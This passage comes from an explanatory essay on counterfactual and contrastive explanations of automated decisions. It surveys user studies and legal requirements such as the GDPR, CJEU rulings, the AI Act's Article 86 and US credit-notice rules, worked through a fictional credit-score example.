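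With about 15 people in each group, the experiments could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Both kinds of explanation were contrastive, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the contrast from the effect of having any explanation. The risk of persuasion probably applies to predicted numbers too. But a test that lets people answer only "higher" or "lower" cannot show whether an explanation would help someone choose the right dose.

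### Ranges instead of single cases

*Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions* (VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) compared two types of counterfactual for refused loan applications. A point gives one value for each feature, such as an income of $854. A region gives a range for each feature, such as $412 to $1,013, and guarantees approval for any application whose values all fall within the ranges. Each of 252 participants saw one type, presented as a table, a sentence or a set of number lines. They answered 12 questions about which changes would lead to approval, whether a changed application would succeed, and which feature of an approved application could change least without the application being refused.

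People who saw regions answered 9.2 questions correctly on average, compared with 5.5 for people who saw points (partial η² = 0.47). They also rated their own understanding higher (18.3 against 13.5 out of 25; partial η² = 0.20) and were more satisfied (partial η² = 0.16). Presenting the explanations as number lines or as sentences made no significant difference to understanding, but people needed about 6 minutes with number lines and 8 with sentences.

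Unlike in the insulin study, people who thought they understood more answered more questions correctly. This association may arise partly because regions raised both measures.

The large effect on correct answers is unsurprising, because a region contains the answers to many of the questions, while someone given a point often has to guess. The effect still matters in practice and supports the idea behind explanation cards, which state how far a recommendation can vary. For a predicted number, a region requires a target set that contains more than a single value. If Anna accepts anything from 980 to 1,020 euros, a flat with a balcony and condition 4 can have any area from 68 to 72 m², but if she insists on exactly 1,000 euros, the area must be 70 m².

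### Experiments with predicted numbers

In the Alien Zoo, an online game, players feed a group of aliens and try to make it grow. They choose up to six leaves from each of five plants, and a regression tree predicts how much the group will grow or shrink. After every second round, some players see a choice of leaves that would have worked better. In the original experiment, *Let's Go to the Alien Zoo* (2022), players who received these counterfactuals did better than those who received no explanation.

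Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022), in *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer*, used the game to compare the closest counterfactuals with plausible ones, which had to come from the training data. Among the 74 players in the analysis, those shown the closest counterfactuals had larger groups of aliens by the end (d = 0.69 in round 11 and 1.10 in round 12), although the researchers had expected the plausible ones to be more helpful. The two groups of players rated the explanations about equally useful, and neither was significantly better at naming the plants that mattered.

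A likely reason is that the closest counterfactuals changed less, which made it easier to see what had made the difference. Kuhl and colleagues point out that new players don't know what aliens eat, so no choice of plants seems more realistic to them than another. People do know something about flats, so plausibility may matter more in explanations about flats.

Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2023) varied the foil in a second study, *For Better or Worse*. They divided 161 players into four groups. One group saw a choice that would have given a better result, one saw a choice that would have given a worse result, one saw both, and one saw no counterfactual. Players who saw only better results did best, followed by those who saw both kinds, and then by those who saw only worse results or no counterfactuals. Players who had seen better results also knew more about which plants mattered than those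 who had seen worse ones.

This is direct evidence that the choice of foil affects how useful an explanation of a predicted number is. However, players could copy a better choice in the next round. This may explain much of their advantage, but probably not their greater knowledge of the plants. The feedback was also limited to "better" or "worse". The study therefore varied whether the foil was above or below the prediction, but did not test whether a reference value of 1,000 euros would be more useful to Anna than 950 or 1,200.

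*Comparables XAI* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) deals with house prices, which are closer to Anna's problem. It borrows a method from property valuers, who start from the price of a similar house and adjust it for each difference. For Anna, one could start from her neighbour's flat at 1,000 euros, reduce the area to hers (820 euros) and then raise the condition to hers (900 euros). These steps present the same −180 euros for area and +80 euros for condition as a series of counterfactual inputs.

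In their user studies, people who saw such steps estimated values more accurately, and with narrower margins of uncertainty, than people who saw the similar houses with simpler adjustments or none. The steps follow the model's actual predictions, so they should help most when the model is far from linear. For the rent formula, a simple linear adjustment would give the same amounts. All participants saw similar houses, so the studies support explaining the gap step by step but do not show whether a comparison is better than a factual list.

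### Contrasting the output with what a person would have chosen

In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) compared contrastive explanations with factual ones, which they call "unilateral". They had 628 people choose the best of seven exercises for fictional characters. A simulated AI system, which was correct about 71% of the time, suggested one. The factual explanation gave all the reasons for the suggestion, while the contrastive one gave only the differences between the suggested exercise and another.

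To find these differences, Buçinca and colleagues scored each exercise and subtracted one score from the other, feature by feature. The arithmetic is the same as for dividing the gap between two flats, although participants saw sentences instead of amounts. The other exercise was the wrong answer that a second model predicted a person would be most likely to choose, a random exercise, or the participant's own earlier choice. Participants answered five questions without help before the main task and five more after it. The table shows their results on the second five, adjusted for their results on the first five.

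| Help during the task | Correct afterwards | d compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | – |
| Factual explanation | 39% | 0.30 (not significant) |
| Contrast with a random exercise | 41% | 0.40 |
| Contrast with the person's own choice | 43% | 0.47 |
| Contrast with a predicted choice | 47% | 0.65 |

People learned more from a contrast with the predicted choice than from a factual explanation (d = 0.35). While they had help, their decisions were about equally accurate with either explanation (56% and 58% correct), and they followed wrong suggestions equally often (58%). Learning was unrelated to how competent people felt. The contrast helped people more if they scored high on a scale of open-minded thinking.

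The participants chose among seven options, but the idea could also apply to regression. A second model could predict what rent people would expect for a flat like Anna's, and the explanation could use that number as the reference value. This might be better than asking her, because participants who had to choose first and then read why the AI's choice was better felt less competent and less free than those who saw the contrast before choosing. But stating an expected rent is less personal than having a decision corrected, so asking Anna for a number may not have the same effect.

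### Do people naturally ask contrastive questions?

If people usually have a foil in mind, as Miller's review concludes, an explanation should help most when it addresses that foil. The exercise study supports this only in part. A contrast with the predicted choice worked better than a contrast with a random one, but the difference was not quite significant (d = 0.26, p = 0.09). A contrast with the participant's own choice should have worked best, but it was not significantly better than a factual explanation (d = 0.16). This may be partly because participants who agreed with the AI received a factual explanation in that condition too.

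Other research suggests that people do not always think in counterfactuals. Warren and colleagues cite a study in which people who reflected on an imagined bad event produced twice as many causal explanations as counterfactual thoughts. Kuhl and colleagues describe another study, in which people who had received a favourable decision preferred a ranking of features to a counterfactual about a worse outcome. Neither result contradicts Miller, because a contrastive question can have a causal answer, such as "because it has no balcony".

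Participants in the driving, insulin, loan, alien and exercise experiments also could not ask their own questions, because the researchers had decided in advance what each group would read. The results are therefore evidence about which answers help people, but only indirect evidence about what people would have asked.

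## Counterfactual explanations in law and lending practice

When a lender turns down an applicant, legislators and courts have some say in which explanation the applicant receives. The European Union and the United States both require lenders to explain some of their decisions, but their requirements differ.

### One refusal, three notices

Suppose Anna applies for a loan to renovate her flat. A credit bureau, a company that collects data on people's finances and sells assessments of them, calculates a score for her:

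score = 420 + 4 × income + 5 × years − 40 × missed payments

In the scoring formula, income is in hundreds of euros a month and missed payments are those from the past two years. Anna earns 2,500 euros a month, has been with her bank for six years and has missed one payment, so her score is 510. The bank requires 540, so it refuses her the loan. On average, applicants who score exactly 540 earn 2,800 euros a month, have been with their bank for four years and have missed 0.3 payments.

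| Notice | What Anna would read |
|---|---|
| Factual | Your score is 510: a base of 420, plus 100 for income and 30 for your time with the bank, minus 40 for a missed payment. |
| Contrastive | Your score is 30 points below that of applicants who only just qualify. The missed payment accounts for −28 points, your income for −12 and your time with the bank for +10. |
| Counterfactual | Without the missed payment, your score would have been 550 and the bank would have approved the loan. |

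All three notices are correct. The bank could also have sent a different counterfactual notice, because an income of 3,250 euros would have given Anna exactly 540 points.

### The case for counterfactuals

Wachter and colleagues developed their proposal for the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. They saw four obstacles to explaining an algorithm's internal workings. In their view, the GDPR contained no binding right to such an explanation, and even if one existed, it would cover only a few decisions. Complex models are also hard to explain to laypeople, and companies want to protect their trade secrets.

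They therefore started from three things people might want to do with an explanation: understand a decision, contest it, and learn what to change to get a better one. They argued that none of these requires the company to disclose the model.

A counterfactual can help a person understand a decision because it is a short "if-then" statement about their own case, whereas a general privacy notice has to suit every customer. The counterfactual shows how the decision depends on a few facts but does not list all the variables or their weights.

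A counterfactual explanation can help someone contest a decision by showing which data mattered. The GDPR gives people the right to correct inaccurate data, but according to Wachter and colleagues it does not oblige a company to tell them which records influenced a decision, so someone might have to check tens of thousands of items. If Anna learns that she was refused the loan because of a missed payment, and she never missed one, she knows what to dispute.

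The GDPR does not address the third aim, changing future decisions. Wachter and colleagues considered this a reason to go beyond the law. They wanted companies to give counterfactuals on request for every automated decision, including favourable ones and those made partly by a person. A company could compute them when it makes the decision, or keep a copy of the model and compute them later. It could also let individuals or auditors query the model through an interface.

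A counterfactual explanation does not always help an applicant contest a decision. If the bank had told Anna only that an income of 3,250 euros would have been enough, she would not have learned that her record wrongly listed a missed payment. The factual notice would have shown her the error immediately. Giving her several diverse counterfactuals would make such an omission less likely.

### The dispute over a right to explanation

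Article 22 of the GDPR restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company may make them if they are necessary for a contract, if a law authorises them or if the person explicitly consents. For decisions based on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, express a view and contest the result. Articles 13 to 15 also entitle people to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

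The regulation uses the word "explanation" only in recital 71, part of the introductory text, which guides interpretation but is not binding. Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman nevertheless wrote of a "right to explanation" in 2016. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied in 2017 that no such right existed.

Wachter and colleagues give several reasons for this view. The European Parliament had proposed a right to an explanation in the binding text, but the legislators did not adopt it. Articles 13 and 14 require companies to provide information about "logic" before they make any decision, when there is nothing specific to explain yet. Article 15, which people can invoke after a decision, uses the same wording, so it should require the same general information. The Article 29 Working Party, a group of national data protection authorities, had read Article 15 this way in its guidelines.

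Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles argued instead that information is "meaningful" only if it enables people to exercise their rights, such as the right to contest a decision. Gianclaudio Malgieri and Giovanni Comandé defended a similar "right to legibility". Wachter and colleagues disputed this argument too, because they found no explicit link in the regulation between the right to information and the right to contest.

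### When a score is itself the decision

Article 22 concerns decisions, and a credit bureau can object that it only supplies a number. SCHUFA, the largest German credit bureau, made this objection after a bank refused a loan to a woman called OQ in the court documents. SCHUFA had given OQ her score and outlined how it calculates scores, but it refused to say which data it had used and how it had weighted them.

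The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) rejected the objection on 7 December 2023, in case C-634/21. It held that calculating the probability that someone will meet their payment obligations is an automated decision in its own right if another company "draws strongly" on the result when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise, the refusal might go unexplained, because the bureau would have no duty to explain it and the bank would usually lack the information to do so.

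A real-valued output can therefore count as a decision, depending on how someone else uses it. Anna's score of 510 counts as one if the bank refuses nearly everyone below 540 points, but probably not if a loan officer considers the score together with other information and often departs from it.

The ruling makes the bureau responsible for the explanation, but the bureau may not know the reference value, which is the bank's threshold of 540. With only the formula for the score, the bureau could tell Anna that her score would have been 550 without the missed payment, but not that 550 would have been enough.

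### Dun & Bradstreet Austria

The CJEU's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025) largely settled the dispute over the right to explanation. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman, CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month, based on an automated assessment by the credit bureau Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B) that rated her as not creditworthy. Yet the information D&B gave CK, including a score, showed her to be a very good credit risk. D&B also said it had given "equal weighting" to certain socio-demographic data.

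CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered D&B to explain the logic of the assessment. D&B challenged the order in court, but the court held in 2019 that it had not explained enough. D&B provided nothing further, yet the city authorities in Vienna refused to enforce the ruling, so CK brought an action against that refusal in a Vienna court. An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought that D&B should disclose at least:

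- the personal data it had used
- the formula for the score
- the value CK had received for each factor
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value

D&B was also to list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check the information. This would have been an unusually thorough factual explanation. The Vienna court asked the CJEU whether the GDPR required it.

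In paragraph 57, the CJEU found that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated mechanism works and of its result. Paragraph 58 describes the content of that explanation as the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to the person's data. The CJEU relied on recital 71 and on the purpose of the information, which is mainly to let people express their view and contest the decision. Wachter and colleagues had not found this link between the information and contesting a decision in the text.

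But the CJEU did not adopt the expert's list. It held in paragraph 59 that neither a complex formula alone nor a detailed description of every step is sufficient, because neither is concise and intelligible. The CJEU thus agreed with Wachter and colleagues that an explanation need not disclose the full algorithm, and it cited the same Working Party guidelines on this point. It also held that complexity does not excuse a company from explaining.

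The objection to formulas is weaker for simple models. Anna's credit score uses only three features, so the bureau could print the formula with her values filled in and a sentence explaining each one. The CJEU ruled out the "mere communication" of a complex formula, so a simple formula with an explanation could still be acceptable.

### Does paragraph 62 endorse counterfactuals?

The CJEU wrote in paragraph 62 that, for profiling like D&B's, the Vienna court could find it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell the person how far "a variation in the personal data taken into account" would have changed the result.

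This clearly resembles a counterfactual explanation, since both relate changed inputs to a changed output and neither requires the company to disclose its formula. The paragraph also follows the rejection of complex formulas and seems to offer an alternative, which supports this reading.

However, the CJEU said only that the Vienna court "could", "inter alia", make this finding, so it neither required counterfactuals nor excluded other forms of explanation. The formal ruling at the end of the judgment doesn't mention variations and repeats that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied. Under paragraph 61, people must also be able to understand which of their data the company used, but a counterfactual usually mentions only the few features it changes. Anna's counterfactual notice, for example, would not tell her that her income and her time with the bank counted.

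Some lawyers, such as the firm Taylor Wessing (2025), read the judgment as more demanding and say it requires companies to provide detailed information on the data and formulas. This reading is hard to reconcile with paragraph 59 if it means that companies must hand over the formula alone, but more plausible if it means that they must explain in plain language what the formula does.

A single counterfactual is therefore a risky way to comply. A short list showing how much each type of data affected the result would be safer, because it would cover both paragraphs 61 and 62.

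Paragraph 62 is also ambiguous when the result is a number. A "different result" could mean approval instead of refusal, or any other score. Under the first reading, the bureau would need to tell Anna what would have brought her score to 540. Under the second, it could tell her that each additional 100 euros of monthly income adds 4 points and each missed payment subtracts 40. She could then work out a counterfactual for any target, if she knew the threshold and the effects were additive. The CJEU referred elsewhere to a "specific result, such as a credit profile", which favours the second reading, but a person who wants to contest a refusal may need the explanation that the first would require.

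### Explaining the difference between two profiles

In paragraph 65, the CJEU addressed the contradiction between the good score that CK received and the poor assessment that the operator used. It held that if the Vienna court establishes that there were two such results, D&B has to explain the difference between them, including the procedure behind the poor assessment.

This calls for a contrastive explanation, which a counterfactual about CK's data may be unable to provide. Suppose the bureau had sent Anna a score of 540, calculated by deducting 10 points for a missed payment, while the bank received the score of 510, calculated by deducting 40. Because both calculations use the same data, no change to her data explains the 30-point difference. The larger deduction explains it.

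Anna's question would resemble Miller's "Why P here but Q there?", because both outcomes actually occur. But the two cases in his definition differ in the values of their variables, while Anna's differ in the model.

### Trade secrets

D&B had argued that trade secrets exempted it from saying more. The CJEU held that a company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's data must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. An Austrian provision that generally excluded access when trade secrets were at stake was incompatible with this case-by-case approach.

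Counterfactuals may make such conflicts less common because each reveals little about the model. Giving more of them weakens this protection, since a few well-chosen ones could reveal Anna's credit formula, as they could the rent formula. A provider could also cite secrecy to justify showing only the counterfactuals that suit it.

### Proposed changes to the GDPR

The European Commission proposed amending the GDPR in November 2025 as part of its "Digital Omnibus". According to EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights organisations, the proposal would no longer frame Article 22 as a prohibition with limited exceptions. SCL's *EDPB and EDPS issue opinion on Digital Omnibus* reports that the EU's data protection bodies asked for clarification of these changes.

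Commenting on a proposal about abuse of the right of access, the same bodies warned that companies should not automatically treat a request as abusive because the person has a purpose other than data protection. This matters for counterfactual explanations because Anna might request one mainly to find out how to get a loan.

National governments seem less willing to change Article 22. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that the governments' early compromise text in the Council appeared to drop the change. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced an agreed position on 21 October 2026. White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, reports that it keeps the existing definition of personal data. Negotiations can begin once the European Parliament has a position, which Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects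 in February. As of December 2026, the existing Articles 15 and 22 therefore still apply, as interpreted by the CJEU.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act contains a separate right to explanation. Article 86, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 9 (Art. 72 — 94)*, lets a person ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies only if the decision is based on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, such as one that assesses creditworthiness. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

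Unlike the GDPR's right, Article 86 also covers decisions in which a person takes part. If a loan officer made the final decision about Anna with the score as one consideration, the GDPR's right might not apply, but Article 86 could. The duty to explain falls on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, which would normally be the bank rather than the bureau. The bank knows its own threshold but may need the bureau's help to explain the score. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right, so it mainly fills gaps in the GDPR.

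It is less clear whether lenders have to comply with Article 86 yet. The European Union amended the AI Act in July 2026 and postponed most rules for high-risk systems in Annex III to 2 December 2027. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists credit assessment among the affected uses. But the postponement covers only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. The law firm Steptoe notes that the amendment leaves the dates of other obligations unchanged, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives the article's start date as 2 August 2026.

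A lender could still dispute that date on two grounds. Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying them have been postponed. The amended Article 111 also exempts high-risk systems already in use before the new date unless their design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Read literally, this exempts existing private credit-scoring systems from Article 86 and most of the Act, though not from its ban on certain AI practices. The right may therefore formally apply in late 2026 but be of little use to Anna.

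The content of the right also needs clarification. BEUC (2026), the European consumer organisation, has called for guidelines on how Article 86 relates to the GDPR. It wants explanations to help people recognise violations of their rights and complain about them.

### Principal reasons in the United States

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that takes "adverse action" must give the applicant the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can request them. This requirement applies whether a person or a computer made the decision.

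Adverse action includes refusing a customer's application for a higher credit limit. It also includes granting less credit than an applicant requested, unless she accepts the smaller amount. The requested amount is the reference value. If Anna asked for a limit of 5,000 dollars and declined the lender's offer of 3,000, the lender would have to explain why it did not grant 5,000.

Regulation B does not allow a lender to say only that the applicant failed to reach the required score. The official commentary on the regulation suggests two ways to select reasons from a scoring system. The lender can identify the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of applicants who scored at or slightly above the minimum, or furthest below the average of all applicants. Both methods produce contrastive explanations, but they use different reference values.

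The choice of comparison group can change the main reason. Compared with applicants at 540, Anna loses 28 points through the missed payment and 12 through her income. Suppose all applicants average 3,600 euros a month, five years with their bank and 0.2 missed payments, which gives an average score of 581. Compared with them, Anna loses 44 points through her income and 32 through the missed payment, so income becomes the main reason. The first comparison is closer to her question, because 540 is the score she needed.

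The lender does not have to give these amounts or say what would have been enough. According to the commentary, it need not describe how a factor counted against the applicant, so it can write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. Giving more than four reasons is also unlikely to be helpful, according to the commentary. If the lender used a credit score from a bureau, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires it to disclose the score and, normally, up to four key factors that lowered it.

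The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, applied these rules to complex algorithms in two circulars. In 2022, it stated that lenders may not use a model if its complexity prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons. In 2023, it added that lenders cannot simply tick the closest item on a sample form. For example, if a lender reduced someone's credit limit because of particular purchases, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague. Because the circulars are guidance on an existing duty, lenders would still owe applicants specific reasons under the Act and Regulation B if the Bureau withdrew the circulars.

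### Which notice could meet which duty

Applied to Anna's three notices, these rules would probably give the following results.

| Notice | GDPR, Article 15 | AI Act, Article 86 | US principal reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | Probably | Mostly | In part |
| Contrastive | Probably | Mostly | Yes |
| Counterfactual | Possibly, under paragraph 62 | In part | Only if it names the principal reasons |

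The factual notice shows all the data used and how much each item contributed, which fits the CJEU's emphasis on the procedure actually applied. It is incomplete as a statement of principal reasons because it lists Anna's income as a gain of 100 points, although her income is lower than that of applicants who only just qualify. The contrastive notice also includes all three features and identifies income as a reason, but the bureau would have to say whom it compared her with.

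The counterfactual notice happens to include the most important reason under the first American method. The version with an income of 3,250 euros omits that reason, so a lender that sent only this version could fail to disclose that the missed payment counted more. To satisfy Article 86, each notice would also need a sentence on the score's role in the bank's decision.

A bank can give all three notices, since they fit easily on one page. It would need the counterfactual least for legal compliance, but that is the only notice that directly shows Anna what would have got her the loan.

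### What lenders and credit bureaus provide

In the two European cases, the bureaus provided much less than this. SCHUFA gave OQ her score and a general description of its method. D&B gave CK a score and the statement about equal weighting, which did not identify the features that lowered her rating or explain why the operator had received a different assessment. Neither company offered a counterfactual. These cases may not be typical, because they reached the courts through dissatisfied customers. Both companies also gave these answers before the CJEU's rulings.

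American applicants usually receive a short list of reasons. The sample form in Regulation B has items the lender can tick, such as "income insufficient for amount of credit requested" and "length of employment". Such a list identifies features but does not give target values or show how much each feature counted. It is closer to the contrastive sets that logicians study than to the counterfactuals of Wachter and colleagues, although a lender does not have to check that changing the listed features would be enough to change the decision.

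Counterfactuals are more common outside the formal notices. The consumer website myFICO, for example, has offered a simulator that estimates how a credit score would change if the user paid off a debt or missed a payment. A counterfactual search works in the opposite direction, looking for a change that would produce a given score. With the simulator, someone who needs 30 more points would have to find a suitable change by trial and error. But she would also see the effect of changes that fall short, which a single notice about the threshold would leave out.
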